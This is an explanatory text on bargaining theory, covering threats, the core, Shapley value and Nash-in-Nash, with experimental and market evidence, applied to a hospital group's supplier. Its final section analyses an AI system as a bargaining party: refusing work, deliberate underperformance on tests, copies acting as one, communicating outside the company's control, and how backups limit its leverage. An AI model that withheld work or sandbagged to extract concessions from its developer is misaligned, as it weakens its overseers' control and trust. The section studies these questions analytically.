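A supplier that refuses to supply takes away only what it was providing. Suppose the group had kept its old system working and could return to earning 50 at once. With equal bargaining weights, it would pay the supplier 30 and keep 70. However hard the supplier bargained, a threat to stop could not leave the group with less than the 50 it would have earned if the supplier had never existed. The group in the main example lacks this protection because it did not keep its old system working.

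A threat to do further damage has no such limit. Suppose the supplier also holds the group's patient records and threatens to delete them, which would cost the group 50 a year. The group's fallback would then be 0, even with its old system intact. It would pay 55 and keep 45, less than if it had never dealt with the supplier.

Without the old system, the group's earnings in a dispute fall further, from 20 to −30, and the price at equal weights rises to 70, leaving the group with 30. Leaving doesn't protect the group, because it would still be without the records at a new supplier, which reduces the value of leaving from 40 to −10. Someone who supplied nothing but could do the same damage could also demand money. If the group earned 50 on its own and the damage would cost it all of that, an equal split would give the extortionist 25.

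Buyers can also bring in threats from outside the deal, as the US government did when it used outside powers against Anthropic.

These threats have to pass the same test of credibility. Deleting the records would gain the supplier nothing once the group had refused to pay, and it could expose the supplier to prosecution. Deletion also can't be reversed, and deleting everything would use up the supplier's leverage at once. Schelling adds that an extortionate threat often works only if its maker can attach it to an ordinary negotiation. Negotiators who are authorized to discuss only the price are harder to threaten this way.

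Even a group that is willing to pay needs a promise that the supplier won't make the same threat next year, and a supplier that still holds the records can't easily give one.

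## Adding other buyers and suppliers

So far, the hospital group has bargained with one supplier, and a rival supplier has mattered only as an alternative. Other parties can affect the bargain in other ways, for example if another hospital wants the same limited capacity or a second firm holds records that the service needs to run. The analyst then has to work out what each possible combination of parties could earn together.

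### The core and the Shapley value

A *coalition* is any set of parties that could deal among themselves. The *core* is the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on by itself. A division that gives two parties a total of 40 is not in the core if they could earn 50 by dealing only with each other, because they would break away. The core can contain many divisions, one or none.

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, always gives a single division. Imagine that the parties arrive one at a time, and that each receives whatever its arrival adds to what those already present could earn. A party's Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders of arrival. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, use a formula that, leaving aside who controls which assets, amounts to:

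value of party i = sum over all coalitions S containing i of p(S) × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

p(S) = (s − 1)! × (I − s)! / I!

Here v(S) is what coalition S can earn, s is its size and I is the total number of parties. The weight p(S) is the chance that i's arrival completes exactly S. The orders of arrival are only a way to compute an average.

### Four cases with a surplus of 1

With one supplier and one buyer, whoever arrives second adds the whole surplus, so each has a Shapley value of half the surplus. The core allows any division, because neither side can earn anything alone.

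Suppose a supplier has one unit to sell and n buyers would each gain 1 from it. If one buyer offered 0.9 for it, another could offer 0.95. So with two or more buyers, the only division in the core gives the supplier the whole gain. The Shapley value averages what the supplier adds over all orders of arrival. The supplier adds 1 unless it arrives first, so it gets n/(n + 1), which is 2/3 with two buyers and 0.9 with nine.

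With two identical suppliers and one buyer, the same reasoning gives the buyer everything in the core and 2/3 under the Shapley value.

If the buyer instead needs both suppliers, as when gas must cross a second country's pipeline, each of the three parties gets 1/3 of the surplus. This is because whichever party arrives last adds the whole surplus.

| Parties | Core | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
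| One supplier, one buyer | Any division | 1/2 each |
| One supplier with one unit, n buyers (two or more) | Supplier takes everything | Supplier n/(n + 1), each buyer 1/(n(n + 1)) |
| Two identical suppliers, one buyer | Buyer takes everything | Buyer 2/3, each supplier 1/6 |
| Two essential suppliers, one buyer | Any division | 1/3 each |

Suppose the hospital group's service can't run without patient records that a separate firm controls. The surplus of 70 then splits three ways, so the group keeps 43.3 a year instead of 55, and the original supplier's profit falls from 35 to 23.3.

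Real rivals are seldom identical. The alternative worth 40 to the group creates a gain of 20 over manual work, compared with 70 from the present supplier. In the core, the group must gain at least 20, or it would switch to the rival. The price can therefore be anywhere from 10 to 60, the same range as in the original example.

The Shapley value gives the group 38.3, the present supplier 28.3 and the rival 3.3. The rival gets a share even though it supplies nothing, because in one of the six possible orders of arrival it comes after the group and before the present supplier. This division is outside the core, since the group and its present supplier could keep the 3.3 by dealing without the rival. Under the outside-option principle, a rival this weak has no effect, and the group gains 35.

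### Hart and Moore's indispensable agent

Hart and Moore use the Shapley value to work out who should own the assets a business needs. In their example, a chef can spend 100 to learn a style of cooking worth 240 to a tycoon who entertains on a yacht. The yacht also needs a skipper, but skippers are easy to replace. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must reach agreement with both the skipper and the tycoon. He expects a third of the 240, or 80, so he doesn't learn. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef bargains only with him and expects half, or 120, so he learns.

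The tycoon is indispensable in this example. Formally, agent i is indispensable to an asset a if, for every coalition S without i, every member j of S and every set of assets A that includes a:

v^j(S, A) = v^j(S, A without a)

Here v^j(S, A) is the extra value that coalition S, controlling assets A, gets from a little more investment by j. The condition means that without agent i, having the asset does not raise the return on anyone's investment. Hart and Moore conclude that an indispensable agent should own the asset. The others need his agreement to benefit from it anyway, so a different owner would only add another party to satisfy.

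This definition is all-or-nothing, whereas the hospital's supplier is indispensable in the looser sense that the group would lose a lot if it withdrew. The two definitions can give different answers because Hart and Moore's is about the return on extra investment. Suppose the asset is a network of bed sensors that a rival's software could also use. Training staff to use the sensors would still bring a return without the present supplier, so the supplier isn't indispensable to the sensors in Hart and Moore's sense, even though a stoppage removes 80 of the 100.

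The supplier may even be what they call *dispensable*, meaning that losing him costs the others a fixed amount but doesn't change the return on their investments. That fixed amount can be large. Conversely, a supplier could be strictly indispensable to a wall display worth 1 million a year and have almost no leverage.

Hart and Moore's definition helps decide who should own the sensors or the data, but to estimate a price, the analyst needs to know the size of the loss.

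### Many negotiations at once

A large buyer often negotiates with many suppliers at the same time, and each one's value depends on who else has signed. An insurer with three hospitals in a city loses little if a fourth refuses. Applied studies often use a rule called *Nash-in-Nash*, which comes from a 1988 article by Henrik Horn and Asher Wolinsky. Each pair agrees on Nash's solution for that pair, taking it for granted that every other pair reaches its own agreement and that those agreements wouldn't change if this one failed. The price is:

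price = w × buyer's gain from the deal − (1 − w) × supplier's gain from the deal

Both gains are measured before payment, with all the other deals in place. In the original example, the group gains 80 from the service, and the supplier's gain is −10 because running the service costs it 10. With equal weights, the price is still 45.

Now suppose the group uses two suppliers to check prescriptions, and neither has any costs. Either one alone would raise the group's earnings by 60, and both together raise them by 80. Each supplier adds 20 when the other is already in place and gets half of that, so each gets 10 and the group gains 60.

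Earlier justifications of the rule assumed that a firm sends a separate negotiator to each supplier and that these negotiators can't talk to one another. Collard-Wexler, Gowrisankaran and Lee (2019), in *"Nash-in-Nash" Bargaining*, drop that assumption. In their version of alternating offers, all the buyers make offers in one round and all the suppliers make offers in the next. If suppliers are substitutes for one another, and so are buyers, there is an equilibrium in which everyone signs immediately. Its prices approach the Nash-in-Nash prices as offers become more frequent.

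The rule can fail when a buyer needs several suppliers together. Collard-Wexler and colleagues describe a carmaker that earns 1 with parts from three suppliers and nothing if any part is missing. Each part adds 1 once the other two are in place, so under the rule each supplier would get half of that, or 0.5. The carmaker would refuse, because it would pay 1.5 in total and earn only 1. If it owes payment only when all three suppliers sign, each supplier gets 0.25, which is also its Shapley value.

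With two essential suppliers, Nash-in-Nash gives each supplier 0.5 and leaves the buyer with nothing, while the Shapley value gives the buyer a third. The difference depends on whether the buyer must pay one supplier if the other refuses. If the hospital group owes the service supplier its fee in any case, it bargains with the records firm over the full surplus of 1. If it owes each fee f only when both suppliers sign, the group and the records firm divide 1 − f, so f is half of 1 − f, or 1/3. A clause making each fee conditional on both suppliers signing would be worth 23.3 million a year to the hospital group.

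### Threatening to replace a supplier

Under Nash-in-Nash, a supplier without a contract has no effect on the price. Ho and Lee (2019) object to this in *Equilibrium Provider Networks*, a study of American health insurance in which hospitals are the suppliers and the insurer is the buyer. If an insurer has signed with one of two children's hospitals, Nash-in-Nash assumes that it would have had no children's hospital if those talks had failed, although in practice it could have turned to the other one.

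Under *Nash-in-Nash with Threat of Replacement*, a hospital in an insurer's network gets the lower of two prices. The first is the Nash-in-Nash price. The second is the price at which the insurer would be equally happy to keep the hospital or replace it with one outside the network, at the lowest price the replacement would accept.

This caps the price much as an outside option does. Ho and Lee show that the cap lowers the price only if the total gain from the replacement exceeds the buyer's bargaining weight times the total gain from the present supplier. With equal bargaining weights, the hospital group's threshold is half of 70, or 35. If the rival's quote is already its lowest price, the alternatives worth 40 and 65 create gains of 20 and 45. Only the second lowers the price, as under the outside-option principle.

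A second weak rival wouldn't help the group under this rule, because only the best replacement matters. The rule also gives the buyer a reason to leave a supplier out. Suppose the two prescription-checking suppliers are identical and each has a bargaining weight of 0.6. If the group signs with both, each gets 12 and the group gains 56. If it commits to using only one, it can make them compete until the price falls to cost. The group then gains 60, which is 4 more, even though the total gain has fallen from 80 to 60. Without that commitment, it would be tempted to add the second supplier later, and the threat of replacement would no longer work.

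Ho and Lee apply the model to Blue Shield of California, an insurer that asked regulators in 2004 for permission to drop 38 hospitals and was able to drop 24. In their simulations, which use 2004 data, hospital prices under the networks most profitable for Blue Shield are about 12% lower than if it had to deal with every hospital system, and as much as 30% lower in some markets. The number and kind of hospitals dropped in the simulations match Blue Shield's proposal reasonably well, while it is hard to explain with ordinary Nash-in-Nash why the insurer would drop any.

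### When joint action pays

Suppliers gain by bargaining together if the buyer would lose more from losing all of them than the sum of its losses from losing each one alone. With equal bargaining weights, the two prescription-checking suppliers get 10 each when they bargain separately. If they merged, they could threaten to withdraw both services, which together are worth 80 to the group, and would get 40 in total. Collard-Wexler and colleagues give this as a reason hospital mergers may raise the prices insurers pay.

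Essential suppliers are in the opposite position. Under the Shapley value, the service supplier and the records firm together get two-thirds of the surplus if they bargain separately but only half if they merge, so the group would benefit from the merger.

Agreements between rival suppliers are hard to sustain. If two identical suppliers agreed to hold out for a price of 45 and share the profit, each would earn 17.5, but either could earn 30 alone by offering a price of 40. Copies of one AI model look like identical suppliers but may not compete with each other.

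Buyers gain by acting together when they compete for limited supply. Suppose a supplier has room for only one more hospital group, and two identical groups want the place and have no other supplier. Under the Shapley value, the supplier gains 46.7 and the groups gain 11.7 each. In the core, the supplier takes the full 70, and the winning group pays 80. If the groups bargain as one, the supplier gains 35 and the price is 45. The group that gets the service then has to compensate the other, for example by paying it 17.5 so that both gain the same amount.

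Collard-Wexler and colleagues note that such side payments between firms on the same side of a market would generally violate antitrust law in many of the markets economists study. Some joint bargaining is well established, though. Ho and Lee mention purchasing organisations that negotiate with makers of medical devices. On the suppliers' side, Demirer and Rubens (2025), in *Welfare Effects of Buyer and Seller Power*, analyse trade unions and farm cooperatives. They consider it highly implausible that union members would subsidise colleagues to work for less than those colleagues would otherwise accept, which suggests that deals that depend on transfers between members are harder to sustain.

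If a supplier can serve every customer at the same cost per customer, buyers gain nothing by combining, because one hospital's contract takes nothing from another's. They may lose by combining if the supplier would close the service unless both signed, because each buyer is then essential. In that case, the Shapley value gives the two buyers a total of two-thirds of the surplus if they bargain separately, but only half if they bargain as one.

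### Which solution fits which facts

The choice of model depends most on what would happen to the other contracts if one negotiation failed. Nash-in-Nash is reasonable if those contracts would stay the same, the suppliers are substitutes, and the buyer expects to sign with all of them. If the buyer has left out a capable supplier and can go back and forth between that supplier and the chosen one, the calculation should include the replacement cap.

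The Shapley value fits better if the other suppliers would reopen their contracts after a negotiation failed. If one prescription-checking supplier dropped out, the other would renegotiate and get half of 60, leaving the group with 30. The group therefore has more to lose from a failed negotiation than under Nash-in-Nash, and it pays each supplier 16.7 instead of 10. It keeps 46.7, which is 16.7 more than it would have with one supplier, so the group and the supplier gain equally from each deal. Collard-Wexler and colleagues note that models of wage bargaining in which talks restart after a breakdown also lead to Shapley values.

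The core is most informative when several equal suppliers are ready to take over immediately and binding contracts are quick to sign. When two suppliers are both essential, it rules out no price, so it doesn't help predict one.

The predictions differ so much because the solutions rest on different assumptions about how much competition the parties face. Under the core, when there are two identical suppliers, the second is always ready to undercut the first. The Shapley value is an average over all orders of arrival, including those where only one supplier is present when the buyer arrives. For the hospital group, the core gives a price of 10, while the Shapley value implies a price of 33.3 if only the winning supplier is paid and each is equally likely to win.

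Even with strong rivals, the outcome may depend on how the parties meet. Abreu and Manea also study a version of their model in which the seller meets buyers at random instead of choosing which one to talk to. The range of possible prices is narrower in that version, but many prices are still possible. An analyst can better judge how much competition to assume by checking whether the second supplier has spare capacity, has passed the hospital's security review and has ever taken over a contract at short notice.

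## Checking the models against experiments and markets

The models' predictions for the hospital group's price range from 10 to 60. Each model is correct under its own assumptions, so choosing between them takes evidence. Economists have tested such models in laboratories and in markets. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the sum, the fallbacks and the cost of delay, then watches volunteers divide the money. In a market, the stakes are far larger, but the researcher has to estimate what each side would have received without a deal.

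### Outside options in the laboratory

In a 1989 experiment, Binmore and colleagues tested the outside-option principle against split-the-difference, which they call the conventional predictor. The principle performed well by comparison. For the hospital group, whose alternative is worth 40, this result favours a price of 45 over one of 35. But the principle may still miss many individual settlements.

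*Experiments on bilateral bargaining in markets* (2011) applied several rules from cooperative game theory, the branch that includes the Shapley value, to a simple market game. A recent rule designed to account for outside options fitted the payoffs better than most of the others. This need not contradict the 1989 result, because a trader's alternative in a market is a deal with somebody else, which may well be good enough to use if there are plenty of partners on the other side.

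### Patience and the cost of delay

Rubinstein's model makes a sharp prediction about patience that did badly in experiments. Zwick and Mak review these experiments in *Gaming with Fairness*. In one from 1990, Weg and colleagues asked pairs of volunteers to divide 60 Israeli shekels. The players took turns making offers, with no final round, and after each refusal the money shrank at a different rate for each player.

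| Discount factor of first proposer | Discount factor of other player | Predicted share of first proposer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 91% |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 60% |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 18% |

The average final offers to the first proposer were in exactly the opposite order. Players did not move toward the prediction with practice, and they often refused an offer and then proposed something that would leave them with less. A second experiment, in which the money shrank faster, also contradicted the model. The results fitted a rule of equal money for both players. Zwick and colleagues found much the same in 1992 when they replaced the shrinking money with a chance that the talks would end after a refusal.

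The result counts against using discount rates to set the bargaining weights. With rates of 15% for the hospital group and 5% for the supplier, the formula gave the supplier a weight of 0.75 and a price of 62.5. These experiments give no reason to think the supplier could get that price. But they may understate the effect of impatience, because the volunteers' only reason to hurry was that their money shrank, whereas a hospital group may be unable to pay its nurses next month.

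Charging a fixed cost for delay produced the opposite result. In another 1990 experiment, Rapoport and colleagues had pairs divide 30 shekels and charged each player a fixed amount per round. In one version, one player paid 0.1 shekels a round and the other paid 2.5. Rubinstein's fixed-cost model predicts that the low-cost player will get all or nearly all of the money. This prediction is far more extreme than any in the table, yet with experience the low-cost players generally got what the theory predicted. Later experiments by Weg and Zwick repeated the finding for both gains and losses.

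Zwick and Mak attribute the difference to what the weaker player can do about an unequal offer. When the money shrinks, he can keep refusing until it is almost worthless to both players, which leaves them equal. When he pays a fixed fee, each refusal costs him more than his opponent, so holding out widens the gap. A stoppage at the hospital group has some features of both cases. Both sides lose the gain from the service during the stoppage, but if the group's reserves run out first, its weekly losses will exceed the supplier's.

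### An empty threat that still changed the terms

Weg and Zwick used the fixed-fee game in 1994 to test something close to the outside-option principle. Pairs divided $20, and each round cost one player $2.00 and the other $0.10. In half of the conditions, a player could also quit, in which case both got nothing and still owed the fees from earlier rounds. Quitting was never worthwhile, so in theory the option to quit should not affect the outcome.

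The option to quit changed the bargaining a great deal. By the third game, when the low-cost player made the first offer, a quarter of low-cost players demanded at least $18 if nobody could quit and at least $14 if quitting was possible. The low-cost player ended up with at least 80% of the money in 59% of games without the option and in none with it. When the high-cost player made the first offer, this happened in 28% of games without the option and 11% with it. High-cost players quit in only 4 of 108 games.

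Split-the-difference does not predict these results exactly either. If both players start from nothing and divide the $20 equally, each gets $10, and most of the strong players' demands were probably still above that. But adding the option moved the terms toward $10, which the outside-option principle doesn't allow. An analyst should therefore hesitate to tell the hospital group that a weak alternative is worth nothing in the talks. It may help even if leaving would be a mistake, perhaps because the supplier's managers can't be certain that the group's managers see leaving as a mistake.

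### What fairness norms do to the terms

The simplest evidence on why people refuse money comes from the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes a division and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing. In theory, the proposer keeps almost everything, but in experiments responders often turned down offers worth less than half, and proposers generally offered much more than the minimum. This suggests that a supplier with the sole right to make offers would run a real risk of refusal if it demanded nearly the whole surplus.

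Werner Güth and Reinhard Tietz concluded in 1988 that game theory loses its predictive power when its answer is socially unacceptable. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton disagreed, arguing that people facing an unfamiliar problem choose an equal division as an obvious compromise and drop it once they understand who has the advantage. In a 1991 paper with Peter Morgan, they added that players who had learned to exploit an advantage often called the new terms fair.

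A 2007 experiment by Binmore, Swierzbinski and Tomlinson supports this view. The volunteers first played against robots programmed to settle on a particular outcome, such as an equal division. When the volunteers later played one another, they began with the habit they had just acquired. Over many repetitions against different partners, they gradually shifted to playing one of the game's exact equilibria. A hospital group that renews one contract every few years gets very little practice, so its first renewals may follow custom much more closely than the theory implies.

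People also insist less on fairness when it costs them more. Zwick and Chen (1999) had pairs divide 50 Hong Kong dollars. Each refusal cost one player 0.5 to 5 dollars and the other 10 to 14.5, depending on the version. In theory, the size of the difference hardly matters, because the low-cost player gets at least 90% in every version. In the experiment, high-cost players made more counteroffers that would leave them worse off than accepting when refusing cost them less and when it cost their opponent more. Low-cost players reduced their demands more quickly when a refusal cost them more.

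As the price rises, a stoppage costs the hospital group less and the supplier more, and the two losses are equal at 45. People who resist more when resisting costs them little would therefore push the price toward the middle of the range, where Nash's solution with equal weights also puts it. An observed price near 45 would not show which of the two mechanisms produced it.

Zwick and Mak also propose that people accept some advantages as legitimate and resist others, just as they accept a basketball team with taller players but would object to a court that sloped toward one basket. They compare outside options, patience and low costs of delay to height, and the right to make the first or last offer to the sloping court. If they are right, a supplier will find it easier to profit from its cash reserves than from a deadline that happens to give it the last offer. They present this distinction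 as a conjecture that fits past results, and the discounting experiments show that even an advantage people accept as legitimate can fail to affect the terms.

### Austrian wages and the value of unemployment

In a wage negotiation, the worker is the supplier and unemployment is part of the worker's fallback. Economists commonly model the wage with Nash's solution, using unemployment as the disagreement point. More generous unemployment benefits should then raise the wages of people who already have jobs.

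In *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues tested this using four Austrian reforms, from 1976, 1985, 1989 and 2001, that each raised unemployment benefits for workers in some salary ranges but not others. The 1985 reform raised them by as much as 28%. The researchers used administrative records going back to 1972 to compare wage growth in the two groups. Austria suits such a test because even workers who quit can claim benefits after 28 days, so a worker who walks out of a negotiation can fall back on them.

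The standard prediction needs two numbers. One is φ, the worker's bargaining weight. Across earlier studies, wages rose by about 10 cents on average for each extra dollar of productivity at a worker's own firm, so the researchers set φ at 0.1. The other is τ, the share of time after leaving a job that a worker spends unemployed, with later years discounted. They set it at 0.1 as well. The predicted rise in the wage for each extra dollar of benefits is:

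response = (1 − φ) × τ / (1 − (1 − φ) × (1 − τ))

An extra dollar of benefits directly improves the worker's fallback by τ, or 10 cents. It also improves the fallback indirectly, because the worker will spend the other 90% of the time in a later job, where bargaining will have raised the wage too. The denominator accounts for this feedback. With the rounded inputs, the formula gives 0.09 / 0.19, or about 47 cents, and the paper reports 48. If some workers don't claim benefits and the benefits eventually run out, the prediction falls to 24 cents.

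Jäger and colleagues estimate that wages rose by less than 1 cent. Their preferred analysis rules out a rise of more than 3 cents, and every version rules out a rise of more than 7 cents.

They also considered several reasons why a real effect might have stayed hidden. Employers may be slow to adjust wages, but the wages of new hires did not respond either, and there was still no effect after two years. Workers may not have noticed the reforms, but a survey suggests that Austrian employees know what their benefits would be. Collective agreements set minimum wages by industry, but firms often pay above the minimum, by over 20% on average in manufacturing. The model also predicts a larger response among workers who are likely to be unemployed for longer, but the researchers found none.

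The standard model can match even a 3-cent response only if φ is about 0.76, which is incompatible with workers receiving just a tenth of any gain in their firm's productivity.

The result is slightly less striking than the raw numbers suggest, because an extra dollar of benefits improves the fallback by less than 50 cents. In the model, a limit of 3 cents per dollar of benefits corresponds to a limit of about 24 cents per dollar of improvement in the fallback, compared with a standard prediction of 90 cents. If benefits improved the fallback only half as much, as the lower prediction of 24 cents per dollar of benefits implies, the limit would be nearly 40 cents. For the hospital group, these two limits mean that improving the fallback by 10 million would lower the price by at most 2.4 to 4 million, compared with 5 million under Nash's solution with equal weights.

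An obvious weakness of the comparison is that few employed people would choose unemployment over their job, whereas a hospital group with a written quote from a rival is more like a worker with a second job offer. Jäger and colleagues consider models in which competing offers set the wage to be among the better explanations of their findings. The Austrian evidence is therefore a reason for caution about fallbacks that nobody would choose to use, but it provides little basis for judging the effect of a strong rival bid.

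### Is delay the real threat?

Robert Hall and Paul Milgrom offered an explanation in 2008, twelve years before the Austrian study. An employer and a worker who disagree usually keep talking rather than part for good, so the main threat is further delay, and what the worker would get in unemployment has little influence on the wage. In the terms of the hospital example, the wage depends on the inside options. Jäger and colleagues call the model promising because it limits the role of outside options in general.

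The explanation works best for people who already have a job. While they negotiate a rise, they normally keep earning their old wage, which doesn't depend on the level of unemployment benefits. But an unemployed applicant lives on those benefits during the negotiation. This makes them an inside option, so a delay model should predict that higher benefits raise the starting wage. The Austrian study found no such rise among people hired out of unemployment.

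Another difficulty is that if talks can break down and leave the worker unemployed, benefits regain some influence even under a delay model. In the earlier formula that averages the inside option and the breakdown payoff, with φ and τ still at 0.1, the response stays below 3 cents only if the breakdown payoff has a weight of at most about 26%. This requires the yearly rate of collapse to be at most about a third of the discount rate, which is less than 4% a year at a discount rate of 10%. That seems low for a dispute between one worker and one firm.

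Many employers may simply announce a wage instead of bargaining with applicants. A defender of the model could point to this, but it would replace the model's explanation with a different one. Jäger and colleagues mention announced wages as another possibility, but note that models of them can also predict large responses. The Austrian data are therefore strong evidence against treating unemployment as the disagreement point, but much weaker evidence for using delay instead.

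The delay explanation is more plausible for the hospital group than for an unemployed applicant. The group's current contract ties it to one supplier, a switch takes six months, and both sides know they will probably still be negotiating next week.

### The pipelines that carried Russian gas

The pipelines between Russia and western Europe are among the easiest real chokepoints to describe in numbers. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia owned the gas but depended on newly independent countries to let it through. The transit countries are the indispensable suppliers here, because they sell passage to Russia.

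Hubert and Ikonnikova (2009), in *Investment Options and Bargaining Power*, estimated what each coalition of countries could earn from gas exports. They then calculated each country's Shapley value, which is the average amount it adds across all the orders in which the countries could join. With the pipelines that already existed, Russia and Ukraine could together earn 92% of the total profit, Russia and Belarus could earn 51%, and Russia alone could earn nothing. Ukraine adds 92% if it joins after Russia but before Belarus, which happens in one of the six orders. It adds 49% if it joins last, which happens in two, and nothing in the other three. Its average is about 32% of the profit.

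The next calculation lets each coalition build new pipelines. Russia could then reach Germany by itself through the Baltic Sea, on the route later named Nord Stream. This was by far the most expensive option, but it would still have earned 57% of the full profit. A third version accounts for construction time. Assuming a four-year delay and a 10% discount rate, it gives the new pipelines a weight of 68% and the existing network 32%.

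| Share of the profit (%) | Existing pipelines only | New pipelines available at once | New pipelines after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 57.1 | 82.4 | 74.5 |
| Ukraine | 31.8 | 10.1 | 16.8 |
| Belarus | 11.1 | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| Poland, Slovakia, Latvia and Lithuania | 0 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

If all the countries cooperated, none of the new pipelines would be worth building. Russia's share rises only because it could build them.

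The options differ greatly in value. Nord Stream, the only one that needed no transit country's permission, would alone raise Russia's share from 57% to almost 80%. A pipeline around Ukraine through Belarus, Poland and Slovakia would by itself cut Ukraine's share from 32% to under 24%, but it takes away less than one further percentage point once the other options are counted. This is because any group of countries that could build it could also build a second pipeline through Belarus and Poland at only slightly less profit.

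Hubert and Ikonnikova compared these shares with the transit agreements and gas prices of about 2001 and 2002. They call the predictions of the version with delay surprisingly good for both Ukraine and Belarus. They also tried the *nucleolus*, a rule that in this case picks the centre of the core and gives each transit country half of what the others would lose without it. Calculated from their coalition values, those shares are roughly 10% for Ukraine and 3% for Belarus. They found that the nucleolus understated both countries' power.

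This success is in tension with the laboratory evidence for the outside-option principle. Suppose Russia and Ukraine were the only parties and could earn 96 together, while Russia could earn 57 without Ukraine. The Shapley value splits the difference, giving Russia 57 plus half of the remaining 39, or 76.5. Under the outside-option principle, Russia would get the larger of 57 and half of 96, which is 57. The gas agreements may fit split-the-difference better because Russia could keep negotiating with Ukraine while it prepared another route. An alternative that can be developed during talks is somewhat like an inside option.

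The fit only weakly supports any rule, though. It covers two countries at one date, and measuring the actual shares requires guessing what Ukraine and Belarus would have paid for gas if there had been no exports to western Europe. The calculated shares also depend heavily on the assumed delay. Hubert and Ikonnikova consider delays of two to six years and discount rates of 5% to 15% reasonable. Across those ranges, Ukraine's share runs from about 12% to 22%, and Russia's from about 68% to 80%.

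The model also wrongly assumes that the countries always reach an efficient agreement. In January 2004, Russia stopped gas deliveries to Belarus, and when Belarus took gas from the export pipeline, Russia shut off everything that passed through the country. In January 2006, Russia cut deliveries by the amount meant for Ukraine's own use. Ukraine then drew on the transit gas, and Russia quickly gave way under pressure from western importers. Three years later, a dispute over debts, prices and transit fees halted the main route for two weeks, and homes in parts of the Balkans lost their heating. Interruptions were rare over the whole period and most were short, but importers could not have predicted their timing from any calculation of shares.

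### The error range of an estimate

For the hospital group, these results suggest a central estimate of 45, with a range from about 35 to 60. The upper end is the price above which the group would leave. It is the firmest number, though it is only as accurate as the estimate of the alternative. The lower end is the price if the alternative counts in full, which the gas agreements and the experiment with the option to quit suggest may sometimes happen. The range reflects a judgment about competing models, so an analyst shouldn't present it as a statistical confidence interval.

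The central estimate assumes equal bargaining weights, and the evidence for them is mixed. Laboratory players often split money equally even when theory predicted otherwise, but they bargained in pairs of similar standing over small sums. Workers in Austria and elsewhere seem to receive only about a tenth of the gains at their own firms. If bargaining between the hospital group and its supplier were as uneven, the stronger side would have a weight of 0.9. The price would be 17 if the group were stronger and would reach the cap of 60 if the supplier were.

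Where two versions of a model disagree, the analyst can ask which kind of evidence the case resembles. If a stoppage hurts both sides in proportion, the case is closer to the shrinking sum, and small differences in patience deserve little weight. If it hurts the buyer every week but barely affects the supplier, the case is closer to the fixed fee, and the supplier may be able to take most of what the buyer's alternative allows. Rubinstein has written that he never thought the alternating-offers model had predictive power. He compares economic models to fables, which can give sound advice without describing any particular event.

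The analyst can narrow the range with the buyer's own history, especially changes in the price, which are easier to interpret than its level. Suppose the group's earnings from manual work fell by 10 million between two renewals while nothing else changed much. At equal weights, the price should have risen by 5 million. If it rose by only 1 million, either the supplier hasn't noticed, or custom is holding the price down, or the inside option matters less than the model assumes. In each case, a forecast of the next renewal should start from the last price and add a small correction. It should also give the chance of a stoppage as a separate figure, based on how often the supplier has cut off other customers.

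## Estimating the leverage of an AI system

Suppose the service that assigns the hospital group's beds runs on a large AI model. The estimates so far assume a supplier that can turn down a low offer and benefit from a high one. The company that built the model can do both, but it is less clear that the model can. The analyst should therefore first identify who is bargaining.

### Who the supplier is

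If the model pursues no goals of its own, the supplier is its developer, and the earlier calculations apply unchanged. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) likewise treats whoever controls the AI as the other party to the bargain if AI remains a tool.

For the system itself to hold leverage, it must prefer some outcomes to others and be able to withhold work. It must also act consistently across its copies and over time, and gain from what the buyer concedes.

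A preference in this sense is a pattern of behaviour and need not involve any inner experience. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* quotes Alexa Pan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who thinks AI systems only have to act as though they can make deals. In an experiment the article describes, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic gave Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks, in some cases offering up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. The model took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid the money. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to take its objection to Fish.

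The experiment gives some support for the first condition and little for the last. A supplier that gains nothing from a higher price has no reason to hold out for one, but it might hold out for something else, such as different tasks.

A model can withhold work by refusing openly or by doing the work badly. Mohseni cites research showing that people can get language models to deliberately underperform on capability tests. But hidden underperformance wins no concessions, because the buyer sees only a weak product and looks for a better one. To bargain, the model has to make its refusal known, which also alerts the developer.

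Consistency is the most doubtful condition. Transformer points out that a person who makes a deal in one chat may be negotiating with a fragment of a much larger system, and that the deal may not bind any other chat. A promise to resume work is worth little if the next copy ignores it.

### Restoring a backup

Bayesian Investor's *Should You Honor an AI's Picket Line?* (2026) argues that AI systems would find it harder to gain leverage than equally important human workers would, because the company can restore a backup. The AIs would have to win over the restored copies or rely on help from people. The essay adds that current systems have little control over whether their goals persist, and that many copies would have no obvious way to communicate outside the company's control.

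Copies of an AI system that don't act together are rival suppliers. If one refuses to assign beds, the developer can start another. If each copy independently has a 90% chance of refusing, the developer needs ten attempts on average, which takes ten hours at an hour per attempt. Even a strong tendency to refuse therefore gives a system almost no leverage if each copy decides independently.

The objection is weaker if all the copies refuse for the same reason. A backup contains the same *weights*, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds, so if training produced the refusal, a restored copy will probably refuse too. The copies then behave like a single supplier without communicating. Mohseni also notes that copies of one model may bargain as one party. But if the refusal arose from one long conversation or from notes the system kept, restoring an earlier state removes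 the cause.

A developer can find out which case it faces by giving fresh copies of the system the same task, reworded and without the history, and counting how many refuse.

The next table estimates the stakes for the hospital group, in millions. It treats the group and the developer as one buyer because both want the service to run. Together they lose 70 a year while it is stopped. In the second row, the older version of the model is worth 8 less a year. The third row leaves out the profit the developer loses to its rival.

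| Which copies refuse | Response | One-off loss | Half of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | Developer restores a backup within a day | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Every copy of the current model | Developer switches to an older version after two weeks and uses it for six months | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Every model from this developer | Group moves to a rival in four months, at a cost of 30 | 53.3 | 26.7 |

The last column shows what the system could obtain at equal bargaining weights if it lost nothing by refusing and valued the concession as much as the buyer did. If it gained nothing from the concession, the figure would be zero. The amounts are one-off because the system has nothing left to withhold once the buyer replaces it.

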